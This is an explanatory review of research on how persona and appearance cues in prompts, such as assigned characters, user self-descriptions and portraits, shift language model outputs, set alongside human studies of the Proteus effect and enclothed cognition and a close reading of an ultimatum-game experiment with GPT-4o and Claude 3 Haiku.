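# How language models respond to persona and appearance cues in prompts

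## What persona and appearance cues are, and how their effects are measured

A large language model generates text by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Those tokens include the prompt, which often describes somebody. A company may tell its model to act as a chef from Paris, a user may mention being very tall, and a recruiter may upload a photograph of an applicant. A persona is a described identity, which can include an occupation, age, traits and looks. An appearance cue is any text or image that conveys how someone looks.

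Interest in these cues comes partly from psychology and partly from engineering. Psychologists have reported a Proteus effect, in which people's behaviour shifts towards what the appearance of their avatar, the figure that represents them in a virtual setting, suggests. In engineering, *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides the work on language models into role-playing, where the prompt assigns a persona to the model, and personalization, where the model adapts to its user's persona. Experimenters in both lines of work want to know whether the cue changes the output, by how much, and whether the change persists with a different model or wording.

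### How a cue reaches the model

Text can enter a chat model in two places. The system prompt holds standing instructions, usually from the company that runs the service, and the user message holds the user's current request. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system prompt that asks for healthy recipes and a user who asks what to cook, in which case the model should suggest something healthy. Developers intend the system prompt to take precedence, and the user normally cannot see it. Placement also affects how models respond to personas. All six commercial models tested in the paper wrote more biased descriptions of demographic groups when the same demographic information was in the system prompt instead of the user message.

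A picture needs extra steps. Software cuts it into small square patches. A vision encoder, which is a separate neural network, turns the patches into lists of numbers, and a small connector network maps those lists into the numerical space that the language model uses for words. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, write the result as one sequence,

[p₁, …, pₘ, e₁, …, eₙ],

where the p's are visual tokens and the e's are text tokens. The connector can be as simple as a single linear transformation. Krojer and colleagues then compared visual tokens inside 15 models with the models' internal representations of words in about three million captions. On average 68% of the visual tokens lay close to words that fitted the image, as when a patch of a tall building matched "stories" in a caption about a building with many of them. So a drawn sword probably enters the calculation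 in a form not far from the word "sword", which is a reason to expect pictures and descriptions to act alike, though not evidence that they do.

Pictures take up far more tokens than short text descriptions, however. Anthropic's *Vision* guide gives a patch size of 28 by 28 pixels for its Claude models, so a picture of 1000 by 1000 pixels becomes 36 × 36 = 1,296 visual tokens. OpenAI's *image cost calculator* gives 1,229 for a picture of 1024 by 1024. The sentence "You are tall" takes only a few. An experimenter who uses a picture to convey height therefore also conveys clothing, posture, age and drawing style.

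Once the cue is in the sequence, the model computes every output token conditional on it:

P(output) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, image, text).

*Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes each new token as gathering information from the image and text tokens at every layer. The network may have learned in training to give an irrelevant detail almost no weight, but nothing in this design removes the detail. It also stays in the prompt as a conversation continues. Software that calls a Claude model must send the full history with every request, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, so a portrait from the first round of a game is still in the prompt in the fourth.

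### Who bears the cue

Experiments differ most in whose identity or looks the cue describes, which can be the model's own or its opponent's. In *Kiss up, Kick down*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave two multimodal models a visual persona by showing them a picture of a fantasy character after the line "You are the character in the following image". In a further experiment, they added another picture with the words "The next image is your opponent".

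The cue may instead be about the user. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) put short self-descriptions before unrelated questions, the way an assistant with a memory feature inserts stored facts about its user. A prompt might read, "I am tall. Should I report a colleague who takes credit for my work?" The cue may also be about a person the model has to judge. *Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) paired a photograph of a face with the question "Is the person in the picture (a) confident or (b) insecure".

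A small change in wording can separate these cases. Neumann and colleagues contrast "You are a concerned mother", which assigns the persona to the model, with "The user is a concerned mother", which assigns it to the person the model is talking to. What counts as a good result depends on whom the cue describes. A role-play persona has failed if it changes nothing, whereas a user's height should not affect advice about a colleague. If a more attractive photograph leads the model to rate an applicant as more competent, the model is treating a third party unfairly. Reactions to an opponent are harder to judge because adjusting to the other side is part of bargaining.

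### Cues with and without an instruction

Some prompts also tell the model to use the cue. Sun and colleagues followed the character's picture with the instruction "Consider your character's traits in upcoming conversations", but gave no such instruction for the opponent's picture in the same prompt. Fang and colleagues never told the model to use the cue. They also had human annotators check that the personal detail was irrelevant to the question, and dropped the 13% of cases that failed. The prompts that Gulati and colleagues used fall between these two approaches, because the model had to judge the person in a photograph with no neutral option and no information besides the face.

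Psychologists call a version of this problem in human research demand characteristics, the features of an experiment from which participants can infer what behaviour is expected of them. *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings*, a systematic review, traces the concept to Martin Orne, who noticed how willingly people played the "good subject" by trying to give researchers what they seemed to want. For example, a participant who guesses that researchers expect a black-robed avatar to make people nasty may act nasty to meet that expectation.

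Demand effects are well known, but how often people change their behaviour to fit what they think a study predicts is less certain. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports an experiment in which participants divided one dollar with a stranger after receiving hints about the hypothesis. The hints changed what participants believed. Of those nudged towards generosity, 57% thought the study predicted large gifts, compared with 14% of the control group and 7% of those nudged the other way. However, the amounts they gave did not differ significantly. *The Game Within the Game* cites a meta-analysis in which demand effects varied widely between studies.

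This problem is worse with models because developers train them to do what the prompt asks. When a prompt assigns a fierce-looking character and asks the model to take the character's traits into account, a fierce answer shows that the model can work out what the picture suggests and comply. It is much weaker evidence of how the picture would affect the answer without that instruction. Leaving the instruction out helps, but an odd detail in a short prompt can still hint that the model should use it.

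The usual remedy with people is blinding, which means keeping participants from knowing which condition they are in. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) argues that this can backfire when a model plays the participant. A human subject's background is fixed before the experiment, but a simulated subject is defined only by the prompt, so changing the treatment can also change whatever the prompt leaves unspecified. Replacing a goblin's portrait with a knight's, for example, may change the imagined speaker's wealth, manners and century as well as how aggressive the speaker seems.

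### What can change

A cue can change a model's style of speech, its choices and judgements, or its accuracy on tasks with a correct answer. Style is the easiest of these to change, and researchers often measure it by counting words. Sun and colleagues analysed their models' bargaining talk with a program that scores features such as politeness and the use of "I" and "we". A model can adopt a persona's way of speaking and still divide the money as it did before, so measuring its style doesn't show whether its choices have changed.

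To measure choices, experimenters favour tasks that yield a number, and they often use the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can only accept or reject the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, so a rejection shows that the responder will give up that amount for some other reason, such as resentment of an unfair split. The game gives two measures: how much the proposer tries to keep and the lowest offer the responder will accept. Sun and colleagues used a version with four rounds, in which $100 was at stake each time and the players swapped roles. Measures of judgement can be simpler still, such as a choice between "confident" and "insecure".

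Measuring accuracy requires questions with known answers. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, and compared their scores under personas such as "expert in math" with their scores under personas based on irrelevant details, such as a first name or a favourite colour. Fang and colleagues instead used open questions without a correct answer and tracked which values, such as preventing harm or personal feeling, the model appealed to at each step of its written reasoning. These values can change even when the final advice stays sensible.

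### Baselines and effect sizes

Each of these measures needs a baseline, the same task run without the cue. Luz de Araujo and colleagues criticize several earlier persona studies for having none. This baseline is still not quite enough, because adding any words can change a model's output. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that extra spaces, altered punctuation or a new order of examples can shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, therefore used two baselines, one with no persona and one with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". Their 162 personas produced more variation than the paraphrases for all seven models and all five datasets.

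Fang and colleagues added meaningless filler as one control and disclosures of major life events, such as bereavement, as another. A personal detail's effect should be attributed to the persona only if it is larger than the effect of filler. On one of their two measures, filler raised the drift in Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning by 11.3% over its normal run-to-run level, which was not statistically significant, and life events raised it by 77.8%. For the much smaller Qwen3-4B, the increases were 2.0% and 23.2%.

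To compare effects across tasks, researchers put them on a common scale. Cohen's d is the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation:

d = (mean₁ − mean₂) / s.

If a model keeps $62 on average with a fierce portrait and $60 without one, and the pooled standard deviation is $4, then d = 0.5. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together; its square is the share of variance explained. With two groups of equal size the conversion is

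d = 2r / √(1 − r²).

For r = 0.24, this gives 0.48 / √0.9424, or about 0.49. That is a medium effect by the usual labels, even though the correlation explains less than 6% of the variance.

*General formulae for transforming Pearson's r to the scale of Cohen's d* (Metsämuuronen, 2026) shows that the shortcut for converting r to d can be badly wrong when the groups are unequal in size. A correlation of 0.25 corresponds to d = 0.52 if each group holds half the cases, and to d = 1.18 if one group holds 95% of them. Labels like "medium" also don't indicate how important an effect is. Metsämuuronen gives the example of aspirin, where an r of about 0.03 meant thousands of deaths prevented.

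Effect sizes given in standard deviations, such as d, can also mislead when the subjects are models. The standard deviation among people reflects how much individuals differ, while among runs of one model it reflects random sampling and the variety of test items, and it can be very small. In the first experiment by Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o's offers, averaged over rounds and repeats, had a standard deviation of $2.84 across several thousand portraits. A shift of less than $3 out of $100 would therefore give a d near 1, which sounds very large, so it helps to check the raw units when a paper gives them.

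### Why a small p-value is not enough

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the cue in fact did nothing. It depends on the size of the effect and on the number of observations. For two groups of n runs each, the test statistic is roughly

t ≈ d √(n/2),

and values above about 2 count as significant. Take a trivial effect, d = 0.05. With 100 runs per group t is 0.35 and nobody would report it. With 10,000 runs per group t is 3.5 and p falls below 0.001, although the effect is exactly as trivial as before.

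Running a model thousands of times is cheap, so studies can detect very small effects. At Anthropic's listed prices, processing a thousand images of 1000 by 1000 pixels costs about $1.30 on Claude Haiku 4.5 and $5.18 on Claude Opus 5.5. Sun and colleagues spent $212 on all their experiments with Claude 3 Haiku. They found that Haiku became more likely to accept unfair offers as its portrait grew more aggressive. The paper reports p < 0.001, although its z of 2.74 corresponds to about 0.006. The pseudo R², which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how much the portrait's aggressiveness improved the prediction, was 0.003. The effect may be real, but the portrait barely helps predict whether the model will accept.

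Ten thousand runs of one model are closer to one participant answering ten thousand times than to ten thousand participants. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) makes the related point that, in simulated surveys, more synthetic responses reduce random noise but not the mismatch between the model and people, which leads to overconfidence. A better check than adding runs is to change something that should not matter and see whether the effect still appears.

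The wording of a persona cue can change the measured effect. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) conveyed the same personas in six ways, including explicit statements, names and past conversations, and collected 10.5 million responses from seven models. Results were broadly similar across the six, but they often differed on which groups a model treated differently. For example, Gemma-3-27B answered yes to one health question when given no persona. When the user message stated a gender, it answered no for women, men and non-binary people. When the message gave a name, it answered yes only for the man's name, and after a past conversation it answered yes for all three groups. A researcher who tested only names would have reported gender discrimination on this question, while one who tested only explicit statements or only past conversations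 would have reported none. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found similar inconsistency across names, dialect, dialogue history and explicit labels. Part of the reason may be that cues carry different associations from the training data. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) suggests that "a Hispanic woman" is more likely to call up stereotypes than "Ms. Hernandez".

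The order of the options can also sway a model's answer, so Gulati and colleagues asked each question in four arrangements and averaged the results. They repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds on seven models. Repetition matters because a model usually samples its next token at random from the probabilities it has computed, so the same prompt can yield different answers. Researchers used to be able to suppress this variation by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, as Luz de Araujo and colleagues did with their nine models. Anthropic's interface rejects that setting for Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, so repeated runs are the only way to measure how much those models' answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

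## What avatars and clothes do to people

Sun and colleagues adapted their bargaining game for language models from an experiment on students. Nick Yee and Jeremy Bailenson of Stanford University published that experiment in 2007 in *The Proteus Effect*, which named the phenomenon after a shape-changing Greek sea god. The paper reports two experiments in immersive virtual reality, where a headset replaces everything the wearer sees, including their own body. In each, a student controlled an avatar and interacted with a confederate, someone working for the experimenters.

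### The 2007 experiments

In the first experiment, 32 students received an avatar with an attractive or unattractive face. They looked at it in a virtual mirror for about a minute and then met the confederate. Students with attractive avatars came within 0.98 metres of the confederate on average, while the others stayed 1.74 metres away. Those with attractive avatars also disclosed more facts about themselves, an average of 7.19 compared with 5.42.

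Yee and Bailenson showed the confederate a face of neutral attractiveness in every session. People are often warmer towards good-looking people, so the confederate might otherwise have treated a student with an attractive avatar differently, and the student might have changed their behaviour only in response. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect* (Martin Coesel, Biancardi and Buisine, 2024) points out that, with this control, the confederate's reactions to the avatar cannot explain the difference.

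The effect sizes in the paper need correcting. It gives 0.40 for distance and 0.38 for disclosure and labels both as Cohen's d, but both figures match the correlation r calculated from the paper's t statistics:

r = t / √(t² + df),

where df, the degrees of freedom, is 30 (32 students minus two groups). Calculated from the group means, d lies between 0.8 and 0.9. Converting the two correlations gives much the same answer, 0.87 for distance and 0.82 for disclosure. By the usual convention these are large effects, whereas the printed labels suggest effects between small and medium.

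These effect sizes are also very uncertain. With about 16 students in each group, the 95% confidence interval around a d of 0.87 runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.6. In a study this small, a difference has to exceed about d = 0.72 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is smaller than that, only studies that overestimate it will get a significant result.

The second experiment used the ultimatum game. Each of the fifty students had an avatar that was 10 cm taller than the confederate's, the same height, or 10 cm shorter, but the confederate always saw two avatars of equal height. The players took turns proposing how to split $100. Height did not affect the students' first proposal. In their second, students with tall avatars proposed keeping $60.63 on average, and those with short avatars $52.06. The confederate then proposed an unfair split of $75 for the confederate and $25 for the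 student. Among students with short avatars, 72% accepted, compared with 31% of those with avatars of equal height and 38% of those with tall avatars.

The percentages fit groups of 18, 16 and 16 people, which would mean that 13, 5 and 6 students accepted. The tall group would then have had one more acceptance than the equal group, when it should have had fewer if height makes people stand up for themselves. A short avatar seems to have made students more willing to give in, but the results don't show that a tall one made them less willing. Height also had no apparent effect on the first proposal. Perhaps the students needed a round of play before height began to matter, or the later difference was partly luck, but 50 people are too few to tell.

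None of the students guessed what the experimenters had manipulated, which makes demand characteristics a less likely explanation. However, people can respond to a hint without being able to name it afterwards.

### The average effect

Later experimenters tried many other avatars. Martin Coesel and colleagues describe a study in which people with an avatar resembling Albert Einstein did better on a cognitive task. In another study they describe, engineers looked for new uses of a technology in public transport. Those whose avatars looked like inventors in lab coats came up with more ideas centred on the technology, while those whose avatars looked like passengers came up with more centred on the user.

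A 2020 meta-analysis combined 46 experiments that randomly assigned avatars to participants. The average correlation between avatar and outcome was 0.24, and it stayed between 0.22 and 0.26 for both behaviour and attitudes. This is equivalent to a d of 0.49, a little over half of what Yee and Bailenson found in their first experiment. The effect is still large for research on digital media, where meta-analyses of violent video games and aggression have produced correlations between 0.06 and 0.19.

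Results varied considerably around the average, from 0.02 to 0.76 in single studies. The meta-analysts estimated that sampling error accounted for 0.010 of the total variance of 0.019. The remaining 0.009 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.095 in the true effects, so most of them would lie between roughly 0.05 and 0.43. Some avatars therefore probably have almost no effect in some tasks. The meta-analysts couldn't identify which ones, because few researchers had repeated the same manipulation with the same outcome. Even gender, one of the most common manipulations, appeared in only six studies. Only five studies measured behaviour after people had stopped using the avatar, so it is also unclear how long the effect lasts.

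Small studies also found larger effects than big ones. The correlation between sample size and effect size was −0.56, a pattern that arises when small studies with null results stay unpublished. A standard correction for this lowered the average effect from 0.24 to 0.18, or a d of about 0.37. The correction may be too large, since small studies may have used better equipment and produced stronger illusions. A later meta-analysis of 56 experiments gives this idea some support, because studies with virtual reality headsets found stronger effects than those with flat screens. Its average effect was 0.23, close to the earlier uncorrected average.

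Virtual reality researchers now treat the effect as established. In a 2025 review in Nature Human Behaviour, *Five canonical findings from 30 years of psychological experimentation in virtual reality*, Bailenson, DeVeaux and colleagues include the influence of avatars on their users as one of the five. They listed findings they considered robust from their own experience, looked for meta-analyses to support each one, and consulted 11 other specialists. The review is good evidence of what the field believes, but it adds little independent support because it relies on the same two meta-analyses and its first author is one of the two people who discovered the effect.

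### Experiments that found nothing

Some studies will probably fail to find an effect even if the average is right. The typical study in the first meta-analysis had 84 participants. Split into two equal groups, a sample of that size would detect a true effect of d = 0.49 only about 60% of the time. A single null result is therefore weak evidence against an effect, and it matters more how sensitive the study was and whether it repeated an earlier study that found one.

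Kocur, Mayer and colleagues (2023), in *The Absence of Athletic Avatars' Effects on Physiological and Perceptual Responses*, tried to replicate earlier findings that athletic avatars lower heart rate and make exercise feel easier. Their 32 participants rode an exercise bike for 20 minutes in front of a virtual mirror, once with an athletic avatar and once with a heavier one, while the resistance rose by 10 watts a minute to a peak of 140. The avatar had no detectable effect on heart rate, on how hard the ride felt, or on how fast participants imagined themselves cycling. Comparing each rider with themselves makes the design more sensitive than comparing two separate groups of 16, but the impression left by the first avatar may carry over to the second.

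An avatar can also have an effect opposite to the stereotype. *Examining the Proteus effect in the Context of Healthy Food Choices* (van der Waal, Janssen and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments in a virtual supermarket on an ordinary screen. The researchers expected people with an overweight avatar to choose less healthy food, but none of the experiments showed this. In the second, participants who saw their overweight avatar from the outside reported stronger intentions to eat healthily. The researchers suspected that the avatar had worked as a warning, but adding a message about the health risks of obesity in the third experiment changed neither intentions nor purchases.

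A larger online replication is harder to interpret. In *LUIDA*, Hu, Yokoi and colleagues (2025) repeated a drumming experiment in which participants were assigned either a light-skinned avatar in a suit or a dark-skinned avatar in casual clothes. Everyone drummed for four minutes with a transparent avatar, then for four minutes with their assigned one. An index of how expressively people moved rose significantly with the casual, dark-skinned avatar, from 6.11 to 6.42. The rise with the suited, light-skinned avatar, from 6.19 to 6.36, was not significant. Hu and colleagues call this a partial replication.

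Comparing the two groups directly is the better test, and the difference between them (6.42 versus 6.36) was far from significant (p = 0.475, n = 158). Both groups drummed with the transparent avatar first, so practice alone could have produced some of the increase in each. Skin colour and clothing changed together, so even a clear difference would not have shown which was responsible.

Finally, an unfamiliar body may change behaviour regardless of the stereotypes it evokes. In *Am I Still Me?*, Fiedler, Merz and colleagues scanned participants to make photorealistic avatars of them. Participants moved measurably differently with a stranger's body than with a copy of their own, but in tasks unrelated to gender, whether the stranger shared their gender made little difference. Researchers who compare a striking avatar with the participant's own likeness could mistake this general reaction for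 the influence of a stereotype. Yee and Bailenson avoided the problem by comparing avatars that were all unlike the participants.

### Lab coats

Adam and Galinsky (2012) proposed in *Enclothed cognition* that clothes affect a person's thinking when they both have a symbolic meaning and are physically worn. They chose a lab coat because people in a pretest associated it with attentiveness and carefulness, and predicted that wearing one would improve attention.

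Their first experiment used the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the letters and ignore the word they spell, which is difficult when, for example, the word "red" appears in green. According to Pacific Standard's *The Brain-Focusing Power of the Lab Coat*, 20 of the 50 words clashed in this way, and people wearing the coat made about half as many errors on those words as people without one. To disguise the purpose of the coats, the experimenters said that earlier participants had worn them as protection from building dust.

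Two further experiments tested the coat's meaning and the act of wearing it separately. Participants who wore a coat described as a doctor's did better at sustained attention than those who wore one described as a painter's, which suggests that the meaning matters. They also did better than people who only saw a doctor's coat or were asked to identify with one. If these results hold, the effect requires both wearing the coat and associating it with doctors.

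In *An Old Task in New Clothes*, Burns, Fox and colleagues (2019) repeated the Stroop experiment and found no benefit from the coat. They had registered their plan in advance, so they could not adjust the analysis after seeing the data. Crude measurement probably doesn't explain the failed replication, because the same data showed effects of one trial on the next as small as 7 milliseconds, which were expected from theory. Burns and colleagues concluded that if the coat has any effect on Stroop errors, it is too small for the original experiment to have detected reliably. That makes the original finding look like a chance result. They did not repeat the comparison between doctors' and painters' coats.

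Adam and Galinsky (2019) replied in the same journal volume with *Reflections on enclothed cognition*. Horton, Adam and Galinsky (2023), in *Evaluating the Evidence for Enclothed Cognition*, collected 105 effects from 40 studies with 3,789 participants and analysed them with a z-curve. This method converts each published result into a z-score, its distance from zero in standard errors. Real effects in well-designed studies produce many scores far above 1.96, the threshold for significance. Many scores just above the threshold, with few below it, suggest that null results went unpublished or that researchers reworked their data until something became significant. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, lists both among the problems that a z-curve can reveal.

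Horton and colleagues found reason to doubt the early studies, but they judged that effects published after 2015 have evidential value. They attribute the difference to better research practices psychologists adopted in the mid-2010s. Two of the three authors coined the term "enclothed cognition" and have an interest in defending the idea, but this makes their doubts about the early work, including their own, more credible. The later studies support the general claim that clothes can influence the people who wear them, but not the earlier finding that a lab coat halves errors on the Stroop task.

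### Four explanations and the evidence for each

Yee and Bailenson explained their results with self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem set out in 1972. Bem proposed that people partly infer their own attitudes from their behavior and its circumstances, as an outside observer would, especially when their inner feelings are weak or ambiguous. In an experiment from the 1960s, men looked at photographs of women while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. When the fake heartbeat sped up, they found the woman more attractive. On this account, a student who sees a tall avatar in the mirror concludes, probably without noticing, that they are a confident person, and bargains more confidently.

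Martin Coesel and colleagues think the theory fits avatars poorly, because Bem was writing about what people infer from their behaviour, and height is not a behaviour. The theory is also difficult to refute, since almost any change that matches the avatar can count as self-perception. One possible test is a study in which creative-looking avatars improved people's brainstorming. If participants had inferred their own creativity from the avatar's looks, those who saw the avatar as more creative should have improved more, but differences in that perception did not account for the improvement. The inference may have been unconscious, though, and a questionnaire would miss that.

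*The Priming Effects of Avatars in Virtual Settings* (Peña, Hancock and Merola, 2009) offered a simpler explanation based on priming, in which seeing something activates related ideas in memory and makes it easier to think or act in line with them. On this account, a black cloak brings aggression to mind and suppresses friendlier ideas without requiring viewers to draw any conclusion about themselves. In the first experiment, 51 students in groups of three used avatars in black or white cloaks to discuss how to punish a video game player who attacked unarmed opponents. Afterwards, students with black cloaks reported a stronger intention to attack unarmed players themselves, scoring 3.13 on a seven-point scale compared with 1.57 for those with white cloaks. Men with black cloaks also felt less attached to their group than men with white cloaks, but women showed no such difference.

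The wording of the question about intentions weakens this result. Students reported what they would do "if I ever played this game using this character", so someone who answered yes may have been describing how an executioner in a black cloak behaves, without becoming more aggressive themselves. Peña and colleagues asked participants whether they had guessed the hypothesis, and none had, but a person could answer as the character without knowing the hypothesis.

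A second experiment avoided this problem. Eighty-eight students used an avatar dressed as a Ku Klux Klan member, one dressed as a doctor, or a transparent one, and wrote stories about two ambiguous pictures. Judges who did not know which avatar a student had used rated the stories for aggression and friendliness from 1 to 6. Klan avatars led to more aggressive stories than transparent ones (2.76 against 1.91). For friendliness, the only significant difference was between the Klan and doctor avatars (1.93 against 2.83), with the transparent avatar at 2.31. Peña and colleagues argued that priming, unlike self-perception, can explain why an avatar suppresses friendly thoughts, but the doctor avatar may equally have encouraged them. The experimenter also remarked to each student that the avatar had come out looking like a doctor or a Klan member, and Peña and colleagues acknowledge that they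 could not separate the effect of the costume from the effect of this label.

Yee and Bailenson replied in 2009 with an experiment that compared being an avatar with seeing one. Participants again had attractive or unattractive avatars. Some saw the avatar in a virtual mirror, where it moved as they moved, while others watched a recording of it moving. Everyone then chose possible dating partners from a set of photographs. People with attractive avatars chose more attractive partners than people with unattractive ones, but only if they had used the mirror. If seeing an attractive face were enough, both groups should have changed. The result matches Adam and Galinsky's claim that wearing the coat has an effect that seeing it does not.

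Other research on priming also gives reason to doubt that it fully explains the effects of avatars. In a famous 1996 study, people who had read words associated with old age walked more slowly as they left the laboratory. Martin Coesel and colleagues report that when other researchers repeated the study in 2012, the effect appeared only if the experimenters timing the walkers expected them to be slow. But people did walk more slowly after using an elderly avatar in a later double-blind experiment, where the experimenters could not have known what to expect. Avatars may therefore have an effect that ordinary primes do not.

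Schema activation combines the two theories. A schema is a network of linked ideas in memory, such as everything a person associates with tallness. Rabindra Ratan and Michael Dawson proposed in 2016 that using an avatar links users' schemas of themselves and the avatar, so that activating one also activates the other. When people consider how to act, ideas about the avatar come to mind as though they were ideas about themselves. This accounts for the difference between the mirror and the recording, and it predicts stronger effects when people feel closer to their avatar. In one study, the avatar's gender affected participants' performance on a mathematics test more when they had customized the avatar.

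Direct tests of that prediction have produced mixed results. Martin Coesel and colleagues count three studies in which people who felt more strongly that the avatar's body was their own also showed a stronger Proteus effect, and three that found no such link. A 2024 experiment designed to settle the matter found that the strength of this feeling made no difference. Feeling that a body is one's own is not quite the same as identifying with a character, so schema activation could still explain the effect. But when the review appeared, nobody had tested whether identification strengthens it.

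The fourth explanation is deindividuation, a state in which people lose sight of their personal standards and follow whatever norms the situation suggests. Anonymity and crowds encourage it. In a 1979 experiment, participants believed they were giving electric shocks. Those dressed in Ku Klux Klan robes chose stronger shocks than those in nurses' uniforms, and participants in nurses' uniforms chose weaker shocks when they were anonymous. Yee and Bailenson suggested in 2007 that virtual reality has a similar effect, because the headset hides the user's own body and leaves the avatar as the main cue to their identity. That would explain why headsets produce stronger effects than flat screens. But a headset also makes the avatar feel more like one's own body, so self-perception and schema activation predict the same result. A better test would be to remind some users of their real identity during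 the experiment and see whether the avatar's influence shrinks.

Martin Coesel and colleagues nevertheless include deindividuation in their preferred account, along with a sense of owning the avatar's body and cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs conflict. On this account, a person with a tall avatar would act assertively because timidity would feel inconsistent with the body in the mirror. They admit that no one has tested deindividuation or dissonance in experiments on the Proteus effect.

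All these theories predict that people will act as their avatar's appearance suggests, but experiments on empathy sometimes find the reverse. White participants have shown less implicit racial bias after using Black avatars, and participants have shown less implicit bias against old people after using elderly avatars. In the study on age, the experimenters told participants to imagine a day in their avatar's life. Experiments on the Proteus effect rarely include such an instruction. Martin Coesel and colleagues suggest that this kind of framing may determine whether people act out a stereotype or resist it.

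## Models given an avatar image in a bargaining game

Sun and colleagues adapted Yee and Bailenson's bargaining experiment, replacing the student with a language model and the virtual mirror with a picture in the prompt. Their study is still the most direct test of whether a model bargains in keeping with its assigned body. It covers only two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024 and long since succeeded by newer ones. Nobody seems to have published a replication with newer models, although several papers from 2026 are relevant to parts of the experiment.

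### Rating the portraits

Yee and Bailenson had changed an avatar's height by 10 cm. Sun and colleagues instead varied how aggressive the character looked, which required thousands of characters. They had ChatGPT describe fantasy figures that felt threatening, friendly or neutral, then used the image generator Stable Diffusion to turn the descriptions into pictures. They removed 739 of the 5,924 full-body pictures for problems such as an odd pose or badly drawn anatomy, which left 5,185.

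Both models rated every picture from 1 to 7 for how aggressive the character looked, and ten graduate students did the same. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the students' average at 0.87 and Haiku's at 0.84. Pairs of students agreed less well with each other, at 0.77 on average, but that comparison flatters the models, because an average of ten people contains less noise than one person's ratings. It is fairer to ask how well one more student would have done. If k raters correlate with each other at r̄ on average, a new rater from the same group should correlate with their average at about

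r̄√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r̄).

For ten raters and r̄ = 0.767, this gives 0.86. Each model therefore agreed with the students about as closely as an eleventh student would have. The students rated around 1,350 pictures an hour, or one in under three seconds, so the models were matching first impressions.

A correlation does not reflect differences in average rating. Haiku's average was 5.17, much higher than the students' 3.92 and GPT-4o's 3.99. GPT-4o also used the ends of the scale more, with a standard deviation of 2.19 compared with Haiku's 1.58, so a one-point difference in its ratings is not equivalent to a one-point difference in Haiku's.

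The researchers also labelled six visible features and estimated how much each one changed the ratings when the others stayed the same. Visible teeth added 2.1 points to GPT-4o's rating, 1.2 to Haiku's and 1.5 to the students'. A weapon added between 1.0 and 1.7 points, and a smile subtracted about 1.4 or 1.5. Covered faces and black clothes raised all three sets of aggression ratings, while white clothes lowered them. The effect of white clothes was about twice as large for the models as for the students. Some labels were broad, with claws and spikes counted as weapons and smirks as smiles. This helps explain why 59% of the characters had a weapon, but only 5% smiled even with smirks included.

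### How much the models kept

In the first experiment, the model played the four $100 rounds against a fixed script. The script accepted every proposal the model made. On its own turns, it first proposed an even split and later proposed $75 for itself and $25 for the model. Sun and colleagues ran ten games for each portrait, five with the model proposing first and five with the script proposing first. Each portrait thus produced 20 proposals from the model and ten replies to the $75/$25 split. The paper uses "offer" to mean the amount the proposer keeps.

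GPT-4o kept $63.47 on average and Haiku $63.13. For each extra point in a portrait's aggressiveness rating, GPT-4o kept $0.86 more and Haiku $1.66 more. The predicted difference between a portrait rated 1 and a portrait rated 7 is $5.17 for GPT-4o and $9.94 for Haiku, but few pairs of portraits are that far apart. An increase of one standard deviation in the rating corresponds to $1.89 more for GPT-4o and $2.62 more for Haiku. For comparison, students with tall avatars had kept $8.57 more than students with short ones in their second proposal.

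The ratings explained 44.2% of the variance in what GPT-4o kept and 28.7% for Haiku. The square roots give correlations of about 0.66 and 0.54. The same values follow from the slopes and standard deviations,

r = slope × SD of rating / SD of money kept,

which is 0.861 × 2.19 / 2.84 = 0.66 for GPT-4o and 1.657 × 1.58 / 4.87 = 0.54 for Haiku, so the published figures fit together.

These correlations look far stronger than the average of 0.24 in avatar experiments on people, but much of the gap comes from averaging. In most of the human experiments a participant contributes one noisy measurement. Here each data point is the average of 20 proposals, and averaging removes most of the random variation between runs. The paper does not report how much single proposals varied, but an assumed figure shows how much this can matter. Suppose that GPT-4o's proposals under one portrait have a standard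 deviation of $5. The averages have a variance of 2.84² = 8.07, of which the rating explains 3.57. Noise contributes 25/20 = 1.25 to the variance of an average, and would contribute 25 to that of a single proposal. Single proposals would then have a variance of 8.07 − 1.25 + 25 = 31.82, and the correlation would be

√(3.57 / 31.82) = 0.33,

half the published value. The slope would still be $0.86 per point. Dollars are therefore the safer figure to quote from this experiment.

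Sun and colleagues predicted each model's offers from that model's own ratings, although they had the students' ratings too, and this choice may also have strengthened the correlations. If a model has an idiosyncratic idea of what looks aggressive and bargains accordingly, this method counts it as a success. The students' ratings would probably have predicted the offers less well, though not badly. If they were related to the offers only through what they share with the model's ratings, the correlations would be 0.87 × 0.66 = 0.58 for GPT-4o and 0.84 × 0.54 = 0.45 for Haiku.

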